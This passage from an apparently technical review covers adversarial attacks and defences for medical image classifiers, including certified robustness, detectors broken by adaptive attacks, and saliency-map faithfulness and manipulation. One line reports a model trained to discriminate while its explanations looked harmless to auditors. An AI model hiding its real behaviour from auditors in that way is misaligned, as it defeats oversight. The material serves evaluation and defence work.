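The linear model shows where the formula comes from. Its weights have a combined length of 0.01 × √65,536 = 2.56, so a change needs a length of at least 2 ÷ 2.56 = 0.78 to bring z from 2 down to 0, where the answer flips. Noise with σ = 0.25 typically moves z by 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. The flip point is therefore 3.1 standard deviations away, and about 99.9% of the noisy copies keep the original answer. The formula converts that share to R = 0.78, the true distance. For a neural network, the boundary between answers is curved, and the formula gives a distance that is safe whatever the boundary's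 shape.

A guarantee of 0.41 is small for an image of this size. If an attacker changes every pixel of a 256 × 256 image by 0.005, the change has a length of 0.005 × 256 = 1.28, about three times the guaranteed distance. The guarantee therefore does not cover the attack from the earlier example, which no one would notice on a screen. A change of length 0.41, spread evenly over the image, alters each pixel by only 0.0016, less than half of one grey level out of 256.

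Extending the guarantee to 1.28 is difficult. If pA stays at 0.95, σ would have to rise to 0.78, and noise that strong would obscure most of a radiograph. If σ stays at 0.25, pA would have to rise to about 0.99999985. To confirm that with 95% confidence, the program would have to classify about 20 million noisy copies and get the same answer every time.

Even ordinary certificates take a lot of computing because the program must estimate pA from many noisy copies of each input. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual number at tens or hundreds of thousands. *RRISE* (2026) describes a shortcut in which a second network estimates the guaranteed distance in one pass. More noise also lowers accuracy, and smoothed models tend to do poorly unless trained on noisy images, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points out.

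The guarantee covers the label but not the score. A chest X-ray could keep the label "abnormal" while its score drops from 90% to 20%, which would move the patient down the worklist. *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a limit on how far a model's confidence can drift from its real accuracy when someone alters the images. The researchers divided predictions into bands by confidence and tested changes of length up to 0.1 on 11 MedMNIST tasks. The limit held in 90% to 99% of bands when the test images resembled those used to set it, but in only 23% to 57% for one common network when they did not. The method assumes that the slope at the original image also describes nearby images, so the limit is estimated rather than proven.

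### Cleaning the input and combining models

An input-cleaning program is meant to remove an attacker's changes from an image before the model processes it. It requires no changes to the model, which suits hospitals that buy their software. But it may also remove signs of disease. Dong and colleagues warn that these signs often cover only a few pixels, so cleaning medical images is riskier than cleaning everyday photographs.

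Cleaning can fail in another way on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity as curves. PGD tends to add small square steps that no heart would produce, so researchers designed attacks that smooth the change until it looks like a natural part of the curve. Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, compared defences against a smooth attack using the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect model. The attack lowered an undefended model's score from 0.80 to 0.53. With a cleaning program called CardioDefense in front, the model scored 0.38, lower than with no defence. Randomised smoothing reached 0.63 and adversarial training 0.71, though adversarial training had an advantage because the model had trained on the same kind of attack.

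An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs a program averages. An attacker then has to fool several models at once, but this is often easy because models trained on the same data tend to share the same weak points. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, tried to make the members differ. They fed different frequency bands of the ECG to different networks, and penalised networks during training for relying on the same features. The table gives accuracy on ECGs with 12 channels and nine possible diagnoses, under PGD attacks on all members at once:

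| Ensemble | Unaltered ECGs | Weak attack | Attack twice as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 33% | 13% |
| Members made to differ | 80% | 24% | 9% |
| Adversarial training | 58% | 40% | 22% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered ECGs by 22 percentage points and yielded 40% accuracy under a weak attack, a trade-off that few cardiologists would accept. On simpler data, with one channel and four classes, it lowered accuracy on unaltered inputs by less than one point and raised accuracy under a weak attack from 67% to 79%. Wiedeman and Wang suspect that the networks were too small to learn robust patterns for the harder problem.

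The ensemble with differing members gave no more correct answers under attack, but it was better at indicating when an answer might be wrong. If the members disagree, the software can pass the ECG to a clinician. Wiedeman and Wang measured how often each ensemble was uncertain when it was wrong, averaged over all possible cut-offs for "uncertain". Under the weak attack, the average was 64% for the ensemble with differing members and 27% for the ordinary one. On unaltered ECGs, however, the ordinary ensemble's certainty was a more reliable sign of whether it was right, so using differing members would lead to some unnecessary referrals.

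### Detectors and attackers who know about them

A detector leaves the model as it is and tries to recognise altered images. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, October 2026) proposes one for radiology that needs no training. It runs the diagnostic model on the image before and after adding a little random noise. Noise barely changes the score of a clean image, but it can disrupt an attacker's carefully arranged changes, and the score then moves back towards the correct answer. The detector repeats this eight times, takes the median and flags the image if the score has moved by more than twice the usual spread for clean images.

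In tests with three networks and four standard attacks on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, the detector flagged an average of 94.8% of altered images and 3.0% of clean ones. Its detection rate ranged from 81.7%, for a one-step attack on retinal photographs, to 99.8%.

Three choices in the test helped the detector. The main test left out images that the model had misread before any attack, and it left out attacks that failed. When Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska included both for one chest X-ray model, the detection rate was 86.1%. The third choice, which matters most, was to stop each attack as soon as the model's answer changed, although a real attacker would have no reason to stop there. The resulting image lies just across the model's decision boundary, where a little noise can easily push it back.

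The false alarms would also be a problem in a hospital. If one image in 1,000 were altered, a detector with the average rates would raise about 32 false alarms for each altered image it caught.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska list "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among the method's strengths. An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind. They argue that it is hard to make a change that survives noise, but they did not try to make one. Others have tried against a very similar detector.

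In 2019, Roth and colleagues proposed a detector that also adds noise and measures how the model's scores change. It caught 99% of altered images with 1% false alarms on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small everyday photographs. In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) first attacked it by looking for changes that still worked after noise was added. With some settings the detector still caught up to 78% of the altered images, so a developer who stopped testing there might have called the defence a success. They then recorded the scores that genuine images of the target class typically get, with and without noise, and used PGD to give each altered image the same scores. Detection fell to 2.2% or less, even with 5% false alarms allowed. Repeatedly training a new detector on the new attacks raised detection to only 2.9%.

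In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues independently used much the same approach and reduced detection to 0%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already reported attacks that got past ten earlier detectors. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) reports that 67% of attacks on its own detector succeeded once the attacker knew about it.

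Given this record, the claim that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against the radiology detector is very likely wrong. The attack on Roth's detector needs only the model's scores for noisy and noise-free images, which an attacker with the model can also calculate in radiology. The newer detector might be harder to evade because most of the radiology attacks could change each pixel by at most 1% of the brightness range, compared with about 3% for the attacks on CIFAR-10, which leaves less room to fool both the model and the detector. Until someone tests how much this helps, the 94.8% applies only to attackers who do not know that the detector exists.

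### What makes a robustness test credible

Most developers now test their defences against adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, nearly all of which had undergone such tests, and broke every one. They needed no new techniques, only a simple attack on the part of each defence that mattered. No single attack would have worked against all thirteen, and they conclude that nobody can automate this kind of testing. A hospital should therefore give more weight to a failed attack by outsiders who had the code and a reason to break the defence than to the developer's own results.

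A credible test also needs several kinds of strong attack, because a defence can accidentally block one kind without making the model more robust. One of the thirteen defences made the model's output vary so erratically that its gradients became useless, and ordinary PGD, which relies on them, failed. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradients over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, accuracy fell to 0%. Mouton and colleagues reduced this risk by testing their models with AutoAttack, a standard set of different attacks.

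If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, they can turn every image the same mid-grey, and no model can then do better than guess. If a model still scores well against an attack with this budget, the attack is faulty. The published results for one of the thirteen defences included a warning sign of this kind.

A robust accuracy figure means little without the attack budget, which is the limit on how much an attacker can change an image. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) gives results for a network that classified 92% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy was 86% when attackers could change each pixel by up to one grey level, 67% at four levels and 43% at eight, and a developer could truthfully advertise any of these last three figures as its robust accuracy.

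For medical software, the budget should reflect what an attacker could change without a clinician noticing, but few studies establish this with a blinded test. The budget should also exclude changes that alter the correct diagnosis, which a limit on length alone does not do. In a 256 × 256 image, for example, a limit of 0.41 would let an attacker brighten a patch of 4 × 4 pixels by 0.10 each. On a chest radiograph about 40 cm wide, that patch is about 6 mm across, the size of a small nodule. A model guaranteed to give the same answer for all changes up to 0.41 would therefore have to give the same answer with and without the nodule. The guarantee would still be too small to cover an invisible change spread across the whole image.

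Tramèr and colleagues found a similar mistake with handwritten digits. One defence was reported to have over 75% accuracy after an attacker had changed 55 pixels, although changing 25 can be enough to make people read a different digit.

### Worst cases and likely cases

All the tests so far ask whether any change within the budget can fool the model. Probabilistic robustness is the share of likely disturbances that the model survives:

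PR(x) = the probability that f(x + δ) = y, for a random δ from a stated distribution

Probabilistic and worst-case robustness can give opposite results for the same image. The linear model's probabilistic robustness to random changes of 0.005 per pixel is almost 1, but the worst change of that size changes its prediction.

In July 2026, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao measured the probabilistic robustness of two common networks on MedMNIST's bowel tissue images (*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*). They used disturbances that could arise in a laboratory, such as blur and changes in brightness, rather than tiny changes to each pixel. The smaller network, ResNet-18, classified 90.7% of clean images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 77% for changes in colour saturation, 66% for poor focus and only 40% for motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean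 images but hardly better with motion blur, at 41%, so comparing the two on clean images alone would reveal little about their robustness to it.

These percentages depend on how much blur the researchers applied and how often. A hospital would need to base both on its own equipment, for instance on how many of its images are out of focus and by how much. The study also covers a single dataset.

Which measure matters more depends on the threat. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao consider probabilistic robustness more relevant to real medical use. They are probably right for a hospital that reads its own scans, since blur is common and there are no known attacks. An insurer that pays claims based on submitted images needs to measure worst-case robustness, because a dishonest clinic can search for an alteration that changes the diagnosis, even if only one in a million does.

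The same training method may protect a model against both deliberate attacks and likely disturbances. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models trained in different ways on everyday photographs and images of digits. Adversarial training usually improved both kinds of robustness but somewhat reduced accuracy on unaltered images. Methods aimed only at likely disturbances preserved more of that accuracy but gave less protection against deliberate attacks.

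## What an explanation must do: plausibility, faithfulness and stability

A model that withstands every known attack can still be wrong about a patient, and a score without an explanation does not help a radiologist notice the error. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, compares such a score to a pathology report that reads only "Malignant, confidence: 94%".

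Developers can explain a model's diagnoses in two ways. They can build a model whose steps a person can follow, such as a concept-based model, which first predicts named clinical features and then derives its diagnosis from them. Or they can train an ordinary network and then use a separate program to explain its answers. This post-hoc explanation is usually a saliency map, shown as a heat map over the image.

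Post-hoc explanations dominate in radiology because many products already rely on networks that nobody can interpret directly. But the explanation is a separate calculation that can go wrong independently of the diagnosis, and researchers have rarely checked it. The same review cites a count of 490 radiology studies from 2016 to early 2021, of which 179 included explanations and only one formally measured how good they were.

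### How programs compute saliency maps

Gradient saliency uses the same slopes as many attacks. If f(x) is the score for image x, the map consists of one slope per pixel:

map(x) = ∂f/∂x

The earlier two-pixel model had z = 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1. If the first pixel is white (1) and the second is black (0), z is 3, the score is 0.95, and the slopes are 0.18 and −0.09. These slopes are smaller than the 1 and −0.5 found when both pixels were mid-grey, because the formula that turns z into a score flattens out near 1. A gradient map therefore shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, not how much each pixel contributed. Many programs also display only the size of each slope and not its sign, so viewers cannot tell evidence for a disease from evidence against it.

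Integrated gradients avoids the flattening problem. The program starts from a baseline image x̄, often a black one, turns it gradually into the real image and averages the slopes along the way:

map(x) = (x − x̄) × (average of ∂f/∂x on the straight line from x̄ to x)

With a black baseline, the two-pixel model's score rises from 0.27 to 0.95. The first pixel gets an attribution of 0.68 and the second gets 0. These add up to the whole rise, a property called completeness. But a pixel that matches the baseline always gets 0. Air looks dark on a chest radiograph, so a black baseline tends to understate how much a pneumothorax contributes to the score.

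Occlusion needs no slopes. The program covers one patch of the image, runs the model again and records how far the score drops:

importance of a patch = f(x) − f(x with the patch covered)

LIME and SHAP, two other common methods, cover many combinations of regions and estimate each region's share from the results. The colour of the cover affects the answer, as the two-pixel model shows:

| Method | First pixel (white) | Second pixel (black) |
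|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 | −0.09 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.68 | 0 |
| Occlusion with black | 0.68 | 0 |
| Occlusion with mid-grey | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Occlusion with white | 0 | 0.22 |

Every row is a correct calculation for the same model and image. The methods measure the effects of different changes, so some disagreement between heat maps is normal. If one method marks a lung mass and another marks the edge of the image, the radiologists' review advises against simply trusting the map that fits one's opinion.

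Grad-CAM, probably the best-known method in radiology, works on the network's last convolutional layer. This layer produces feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on, which are small grids showing where in the image each learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average slope αₖ, adds them up and sets negative totals to zero:

αₖ = average of ∂z/∂Aₖ over all cells of the grid

map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

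Suppose Grad-CAM combines two feature maps on a 2 × 2 grid, one for each of two patterns. Pattern 1 appears in the top left cell with strength 4 and has an average slope of 0.5, so that cell gets 4 × 0.5 = 2. Pattern 2 appears in the bottom right cell with strength 2 and has an average slope of −0.25. That cell would get −0.5, but Grad-CAM sets negative values to 0, so the viewer can't see that pattern 2 counted against the disease.

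Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, common networks end in a grid of 7 × 7 cells, so the smooth heat map is enlarged from 49 numbers. On a chest radiograph 40 cm wide, each cell is nearly 6 cm across, far larger than a small nodule.

### Three properties that can come apart

Plausibility is how closely an explanation agrees with what an expert would point to. Faithfulness is how accurately it shows what the model used. Stability means the explanation changes when the model's output changes and stays the same otherwise.

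Suppose a hospital's mobile X-ray machine prints a label in the corner of each image. Patients too ill to walk get mobile X-rays, and many of them have pneumonia, so a model learns to use the label to predict pneumonia. It gives a score of 0.90 to a patient with pneumonia in her right lung. Covering the label lowers the score to 0.15, but covering the diseased part of the lung leaves it at 0.90. The radiologists' review describes similar cases in practice, in which pneumonia and COVID-19 models relied on signs of portable imaging.

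A program that only highlights dense areas would mark the pneumonia. A radiologist would find its map plausible and reassuring, but the map is not faithful, because the model ignored that part of the image. The map is not stable either, because it stays the same when someone covers the label and the model's score collapses.

An occlusion map would mark the label. That map looks absurd to a radiologist, but it is faithful. It is also the more useful of the two explanations because it shows that the model cannot be trusted on patients imaged on another machine.

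Stability alone is easy to achieve and has little value. A program could colour the same corner of every image, with a brightness equal to the model's score. This map would change exactly when the score changes, but it would be neither plausible nor faithful.

Plausibility is the easiest of the three to measure. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) uses intersection over union, which is the area shared by the map and the expert's outline divided by the total area they cover together. If a lesion covers 100 pixels, the map marks 150 and they share 50, the result is 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25. A simpler measure is how often the brightest point of the map lies inside the lesion. One study cited in the radiologists' review found a rate of 41% for Grad-CAM on mammograms. Three-dimensional scans may be harder. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist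 judged 150 Grad-CAM maps. Of these, 37 marked a slice containing the lesion, and none accurately marked its core.

A low figure is hard to interpret because the map may be bad, or it may correctly show that the model relied on something outside the lesion.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested whether a model is more likely to be wrong when its explanation highlights an implausible region, which would let hospitals use plausibility as an alarm. The study covered two network designs and three explanation methods at three sites in two countries. Plausibility added almost nothing to the model's own confidence as a predictor of errors. For one network at a new site, plausibility was clearly related to errors, but in the opposite direction from the training hospital, so an alarm set up at the training hospital made error detection worse.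 The researchers' explanation is that confident false positives come from something in the chest that resembles disease, so the map highlights the chest as it would for a real finding.

Training a model to focus on the same image regions as experts does not guarantee that its explanation maps are faithful. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compared several such training methods on images with a planted shortcut. Plausibility improved more consistently than faithfulness, and one method made the model less dependent on the shortcut but its maps less faithful.

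### Testing faithfulness

One test is to replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compute the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the model learned and probably reflects edges and textures in the image.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied this randomisation test to eight saliency methods on chest radiographs. Five methods failed it for pneumothorax and two for pneumonia. They also measured how well each map located the disease, on a scale where 1 means that every diseased pixel ranks above every healthy one. XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions, did best, with 0.22 for pneumothorax and 0.52 for pneumonia. Its maps were therefore the most plausible, but it failed the randomisation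 test for both diseases, so they did not clearly depend on the model. Grad-CAM passed for both, but located pneumothorax no better than a fixed picture of where the disease usually occurs.

The researchers also trained two networks of the same design, and most methods gave noticeably different saliency maps for the two. All eight methods failed at least one of the study's criteria. Networks trained to outline disease located it better than any saliency map, scoring 0.40 for pneumothorax and 0.60 for pneumonia, and Arun and colleagues recommend using them when the clinician needs to know location. They acknowledge that a model may rely on a chest tube outside the diseased area, in which case a faithful map would score badly on location.

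The results vary with the images and networks. Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, ran similar tests with six methods on X-rays of arms and hands. Five, including XRAI, passed the randomisation test, but no method met all four criteria. Even the best located abnormalities less well than radiologists, scoring 0.59 against 0.82. Other methods, such as Eigen-CAM, fail the randomisation test outright. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports that Eigen-CAM's maps had a correlation of 1.000 with the originals after the network had lost all ability to classify.

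Passing the randomisation test shows only that a map depends on the model. To test whether the map marks the regions the model relies on, researchers use deletion and insertion. In a deletion test, they cover patches of the image in order, starting with those the map ranks highest, and record the model's confidence at each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. In an insertion test, they start from an empty image and restore the patches in the same order, and confidence should rise quickly.

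The usual summary is the area under the confidence curve. Suppose that an image has four patches and that confidence starts at 0.9. If deleting the patches in the order given by one map lowers confidence to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the area is 0.28. If the order given by another map produces 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the area is 0.63. The first map has the smaller area because it ranked the important patches higher. In the example of the mobile X-ray machine, the map of the label would have a smaller area than the map of the pneumonia, and so would score better on this test.

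Covering parts of an image with black squares makes it look like nothing in the training data, so the model's confidence may fall because of the squares themselves. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured how much this matters, using 1,022 breast MRI samples. Each sample showed one breast and was labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The model was a vision transformer, which cuts images into patches and calculates how much weight, known as attention, to give each patch. The study compared seven saliency methods, two that display the attention itself and five that also use gradients.

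They deleted patches in four ways: by covering them with an extreme dark value, an extreme bright value or the darkest value in the scan, or by removing them from the network's attention calculation. The table gives deletion areas (lower is better) for four of the slope-based methods and for patches deleted in random order.

| Order of deletion | Extreme dark | Extreme bright | Darkest in scan | Patch removed |
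|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends on the cover. The change at the top of the table is weak evidence for this, because Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap places by margins well within the statistical uncertainty. The comparison with deleting patches in random order provides stronger evidence. With the extreme dark cover, the best method barely beats random deletion and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. When patches are removed from the calculation instead, every method clearly beats random deletion. A developer could therefore conclude that HiResCAM is useless or that it works, depending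 on which procedure they used.

The two attention methods produce the same map whatever diagnosis the user asks about, while the slope-based methods can explain a particular one, such as "malignant". When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three diagnoses for a fairer comparison, its deletion area worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, while both attention methods scored better, at about 0.41. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from producing a map for a specific diagnosis.

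The model was mediocre, with 57% accuracy, and the ranking might differ for a better one. The researchers argue correctly that a map should be faithful even to a bad model, but this does not establish whether their results apply to better models. The study still shows why maps need to be tested as well as looked at. In the malignant example the researchers show, every slope-based method highlighted the lesion, though the methods differed considerably in the deletion test.

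Deletion can also favour blurred maps. *SVD-Fusion CAM* found that on medical images, deletion guided by a finely detailed map removes scattered pixels, which damages the image less than removing one solid block. A detailed map can therefore score badly even if it marks the right structures.

Vision-language models can also explain their answers in writing, but the radiologists' review warns that such text may be a believable story unrelated to how the model reached its answer. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) applied three checks to these models' heat maps: whether they overlapped with experts' marks more than with boxes placed elsewhere, how well they matched outlines drawn by radiologists, and whether covering the highlighted patches changed the answer. The last check took 256 runs of the model per image. Every medical vision-language model in the study failed at least one check, whereas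 ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three.

### Stability under attack

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, used attacks to test both parts of stability. They trained two networks to recognise five findings on chest radiographs, including fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart, and tested seven saliency methods on 202 images.

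In one experiment, an attack program altered each radiograph so that the network's prediction flipped while the heat map stayed the same. The AUC fell from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05, which means the ranking was almost completely reversed. In one example, the predicted probability of a partly collapsed lung fell from 67.1% to 2%, but the heat map still marked much the same area.

In the other experiment, the program kept the answer fixed and shifted the map towards a square in the top right corner, where there is nothing to diagnose. The maps moved, but the AUC stayed at 0.88. The table gives the results for DenseNet-121, one of the networks. Similarity is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with no structure in common.

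| Method | AUC, answer attacked | Similarity to original map, answer attacked | Similarity to original map, map attacked | Similarity to planted square, map attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × image | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
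| SmoothGrad | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| XRAI | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise stability in one number, the prediction-saliency correlation (PSC). For each image, they measure how much the prediction and the saliency map changed, then correlate the two measurements across all images. A PSC of 1 would mean that maps and predictions always change together, and they count anything above 0.5 as high. Across both networks, PSC was 0.02 to 0.26 when they attacked the prediction and 0.01 to 0.13 when they attacked the map.

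These low values describe the worst case. The attack program searched for images on which map and prediction disagree, so a successful attack produces a low correlation. In the second experiment, the predictions hardly changed, so they could not correlate strongly with anything. PSC on attacked images is therefore weak evidence of how often maps mislead on ordinary ones.

The researchers also tested a commercial vendor's research prototype with a transfer attack, using adversarial examples made with three models of their own. The prototype's average AUC across four findings fell by 8.6%, while its heat maps kept a similarity of more than 0.88 to the originals. The drop is much smaller than in attacks with full knowledge of the model, but anyone who checked the prototype's answers against its heat maps would have had little sign that something had changed.

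Comparing several explanation methods may not show whether an explanation is faithful. Zhang and colleagues found that different methods can agree on an altered image even when none of them is faithful to the prediction.

Two radiologists then tried to spot the altered images. After practising on 150 labelled pairs, each saw 270 pairs of one original and one altered radiograph in random order. The radiologist with 15 years of experience picked the altered image in 121 pairs (44.8%), and the one with two years did so in 63 (23.3%). Guessing would give 135 correct picks on average, with a standard deviation of about 8.

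The score of 121 is 1.7 standard deviations below the average for guessing, and a guesser would land at least that far from the average, in either direction, about one time in ten. This fits the researchers' conclusion that the changes are very hard to see. The score of 63 is almost nine standard deviations below the average, far too low to be the result of guessing. If the reader had to choose one image in every pair, they could evidently tell the two apart but mistook the originals for the altered copies, and swapping every answer would have given 77% correct. Perhaps the altered copies looked smoother and the reader took the natural grain of the originals for tampering, although the practice pairs should have corrected that. If readers could leave a pair unanswered and this counted as an error, unanswered pairs could explain a score below 50%.

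The 23.3% is therefore poor evidence that the changes were invisible. The gap between the two readers is also poor evidence that experience helps, although Zhang and colleagues interpret it that way.

Ordinary image problems can shift maps as well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues applied lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise to skin, retinal and chest images, and also attacked the maps directly. The results depend heavily on the similarity measure. For a common network on compressed skin images, maps from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, had a structural similarity of 0.78 to the originals, against 0.61 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad did better on pixel-by-pixel distance, where lower is better, with 9.6 against 25.9 for Grad-CAM++.

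SmoothGrad averages the slopes over several noisy copies of the image. In this network its similarity was 0.61 or 0.62 under all three image problems and under the attack, even though compression lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 77% and lower contrast barely affected it. This suggests that much of the difference came from the random noise SmoothGrad adds. Two runs on an unchanged image might differ almost as much, which hospitals can check by computing the same map twice.

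### Why a map can move while the answer stays put

A tiny change to an image can completely change a gradient map without changing the model's output. Suppose a model outputs the brighter of two pixels, max(x₁, x₂). If the pixels are 0.501 and 0.500, the output is 0.501 and depends only on the first pixel, so the gradient map is (1, 0). If each pixel changes by 0.001, to 0.500 and 0.501, the output stays the same but the map becomes (0, 1), because the gradient jumps where the two pixels are equal. Each map is faithful to the model at its own image, but the maps are not stable.

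On a graph with one axis per pixel, all images with an output of 0.501 lie on a line with a right-angled corner. The gradient is perpendicular to this line, just as the steepest way up a hill is perpendicular to its contour lines. Moving an image along the line and around the corner therefore turns its gradient by 90 degrees without changing its output.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that the same happens in large networks. Most networks set negative totals to zero in each layer, so their outputs are made of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, and the slopes jump where an image crosses an edge. For an image of 65,536 pixels, the images with the same output form a surface with 65,535 dimensions, which gives an attacker many directions to search for an edge without changing the output.

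Their attack looks for an altered image x′ that makes the following sum small:

‖map(x′) − target map‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

The first part pulls the map towards any picture the attacker chooses, the second keeps the output where it was, and γ sets the balance between them. Dombrowski and colleagues tested six explanation methods on 100 everyday photographs each. They gave a picture of a dog the map of a cat, and in another case made the map show a sentence saying that someone had manipulated it. Every image kept its classification, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

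Later attacks need less access or target newer models. *eXIAA* (2025) disrupted maps without using the model's internals, and *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) moved the maps of models that match images with text. A dishonest developer can also manipulate the model instead of the image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes how researchers trained a model to discriminate between people while its LIME and SHAP explanations looked harmless, so an auditor who relied on those explanations would have approved it.

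Dombrowski and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a map can move. It applies to gradient maps scaled to length 1, in networks whose sharp edges have been rounded off:

change in the map ≤ β × C × (distance travelled along the surface of equal output)

C depends on the network's weights, and β sets how sharp the edges are. In an ordinary network β is effectively infinite, so the limit disappears. The proposed remedy computes the map from a copy of the network with a small β, while the original network still makes the diagnosis. In the two-pixel model with β = 1, each pixel's share stays at about 0.50 after the change. In the experiments, such maps were considerably harder to manipulate, even when the attack accounted for the smoothing.

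The remedy makes the map less faithful, because the map now describes a slightly different network from the one that made the diagnosis. If the two pixels are 0.8 and 0.2, the original model's output depends only on the first, but the smoothed map gives 35% of the credit to the second. A hospital would have to decide whether it prefers a steady map or an exact one. Dombrowski and colleagues left open whether training could instead produce networks whose surfaces bend less, which would make the original model's maps harder to change.

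## Whether robust training makes explanations better

Adversarial training might produce such networks, because it penalises a model whose output changes sharply when an image changes slightly. It also seems to make saliency maps clearer. The gradient map of an ordinary network tends to look like random speckle, whereas the map of an adversarially trained one shows recognisable outlines. Tsipras and colleagues noticed this early on and called it an unexpected benefit of robustness.

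If the benefit carries over to medical images, a hospital could get protection from attacks and better explanations from the same training. The argument for expecting this has four steps:

1. Robust training stops a model from relying on fragile patterns, which a tiny change can erase.
2. The patterns that remain are the ones experts use.
3. The model's saliency maps therefore point to the disease.
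4. Clinicians can therefore use the maps to judge whether the model is right.

### Why robust models have clearer maps

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, proved that robustness and clear maps are the same thing in a simple linear model. Suppose that the model has weights w and no constant term, so that its score is z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and its answer flips at z = 0. The most efficient attack changes the pixels in proportion to their weights. An attack of length d then shifts z by d × ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the combined length of the weights. The shortest change that flips the answer therefore has the length

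distance to the decision boundary = |w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …| / ‖w‖

Etmann and colleagues measure how much a saliency map resembles the image by multiplying each pixel by its value in the map, adding up the products and dividing by the map's length:

alignment = |map₁x₁ + map₂x₂ + …| / ‖map‖

The gradient map of a linear model is its list of weights, so the two formulas give the same number. In the earlier model with 65,536 pixels, the distance was 0.78, so the alignment is also 0.78 if that model has no constant term. A linear model without a constant term becomes harder to fool on an image only if its map becomes more like that image.

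The equality fails when the model has a constant term. The two-pixel model had z = 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1, and its weight vector has length 4.47. If both pixels are mid-grey (0.5), z is 0, so the image lies exactly on the decision boundary and the slightest change can flip the answer. Its alignment is still 1 ÷ 4.47 = 0.22.

Neural networks also have constant terms, and their slopes change from image to image. Etmann and colleagues tested how much of the link remains by training 16 networks on handwritten digits and seven on everyday photographs from ImageNet. They made some more robust than others by penalising steep slopes, which has a similar effect to adversarial training. On average, the more robust networks had higher alignment, though the rise levelled off among the digit networks.

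Comparing individual images gave a different result. For digits, alignment rose with distance to the boundary, but for photographs the two showed no visible correlation in any of the networks. Etmann and colleagues attribute this to the photograph networks being much less linear. Networks for radiographs are probably more like the photograph networks, so a radiologist could not infer from an unusually clear map that the answer for that patient is hard to overturn.

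### A map can match the image and miss the disease

Alignment compares the map with the whole image, not with the diseased part of it. In the earlier mobile X-ray example, a model used the printed label in the corner to predict pneumonia. Suppose a linear model with no constant term takes such an image as input, and each pixel value is the difference from the average radiograph. One patient's image differs from the average in only two pixels. The label pixel is 0.8 brighter and the pneumonia pixel is 0.6 brighter.

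| What the model uses | Distance to the boundary | Alignment with the image | What the map shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the label | 0.8 | 0.8 | The label |
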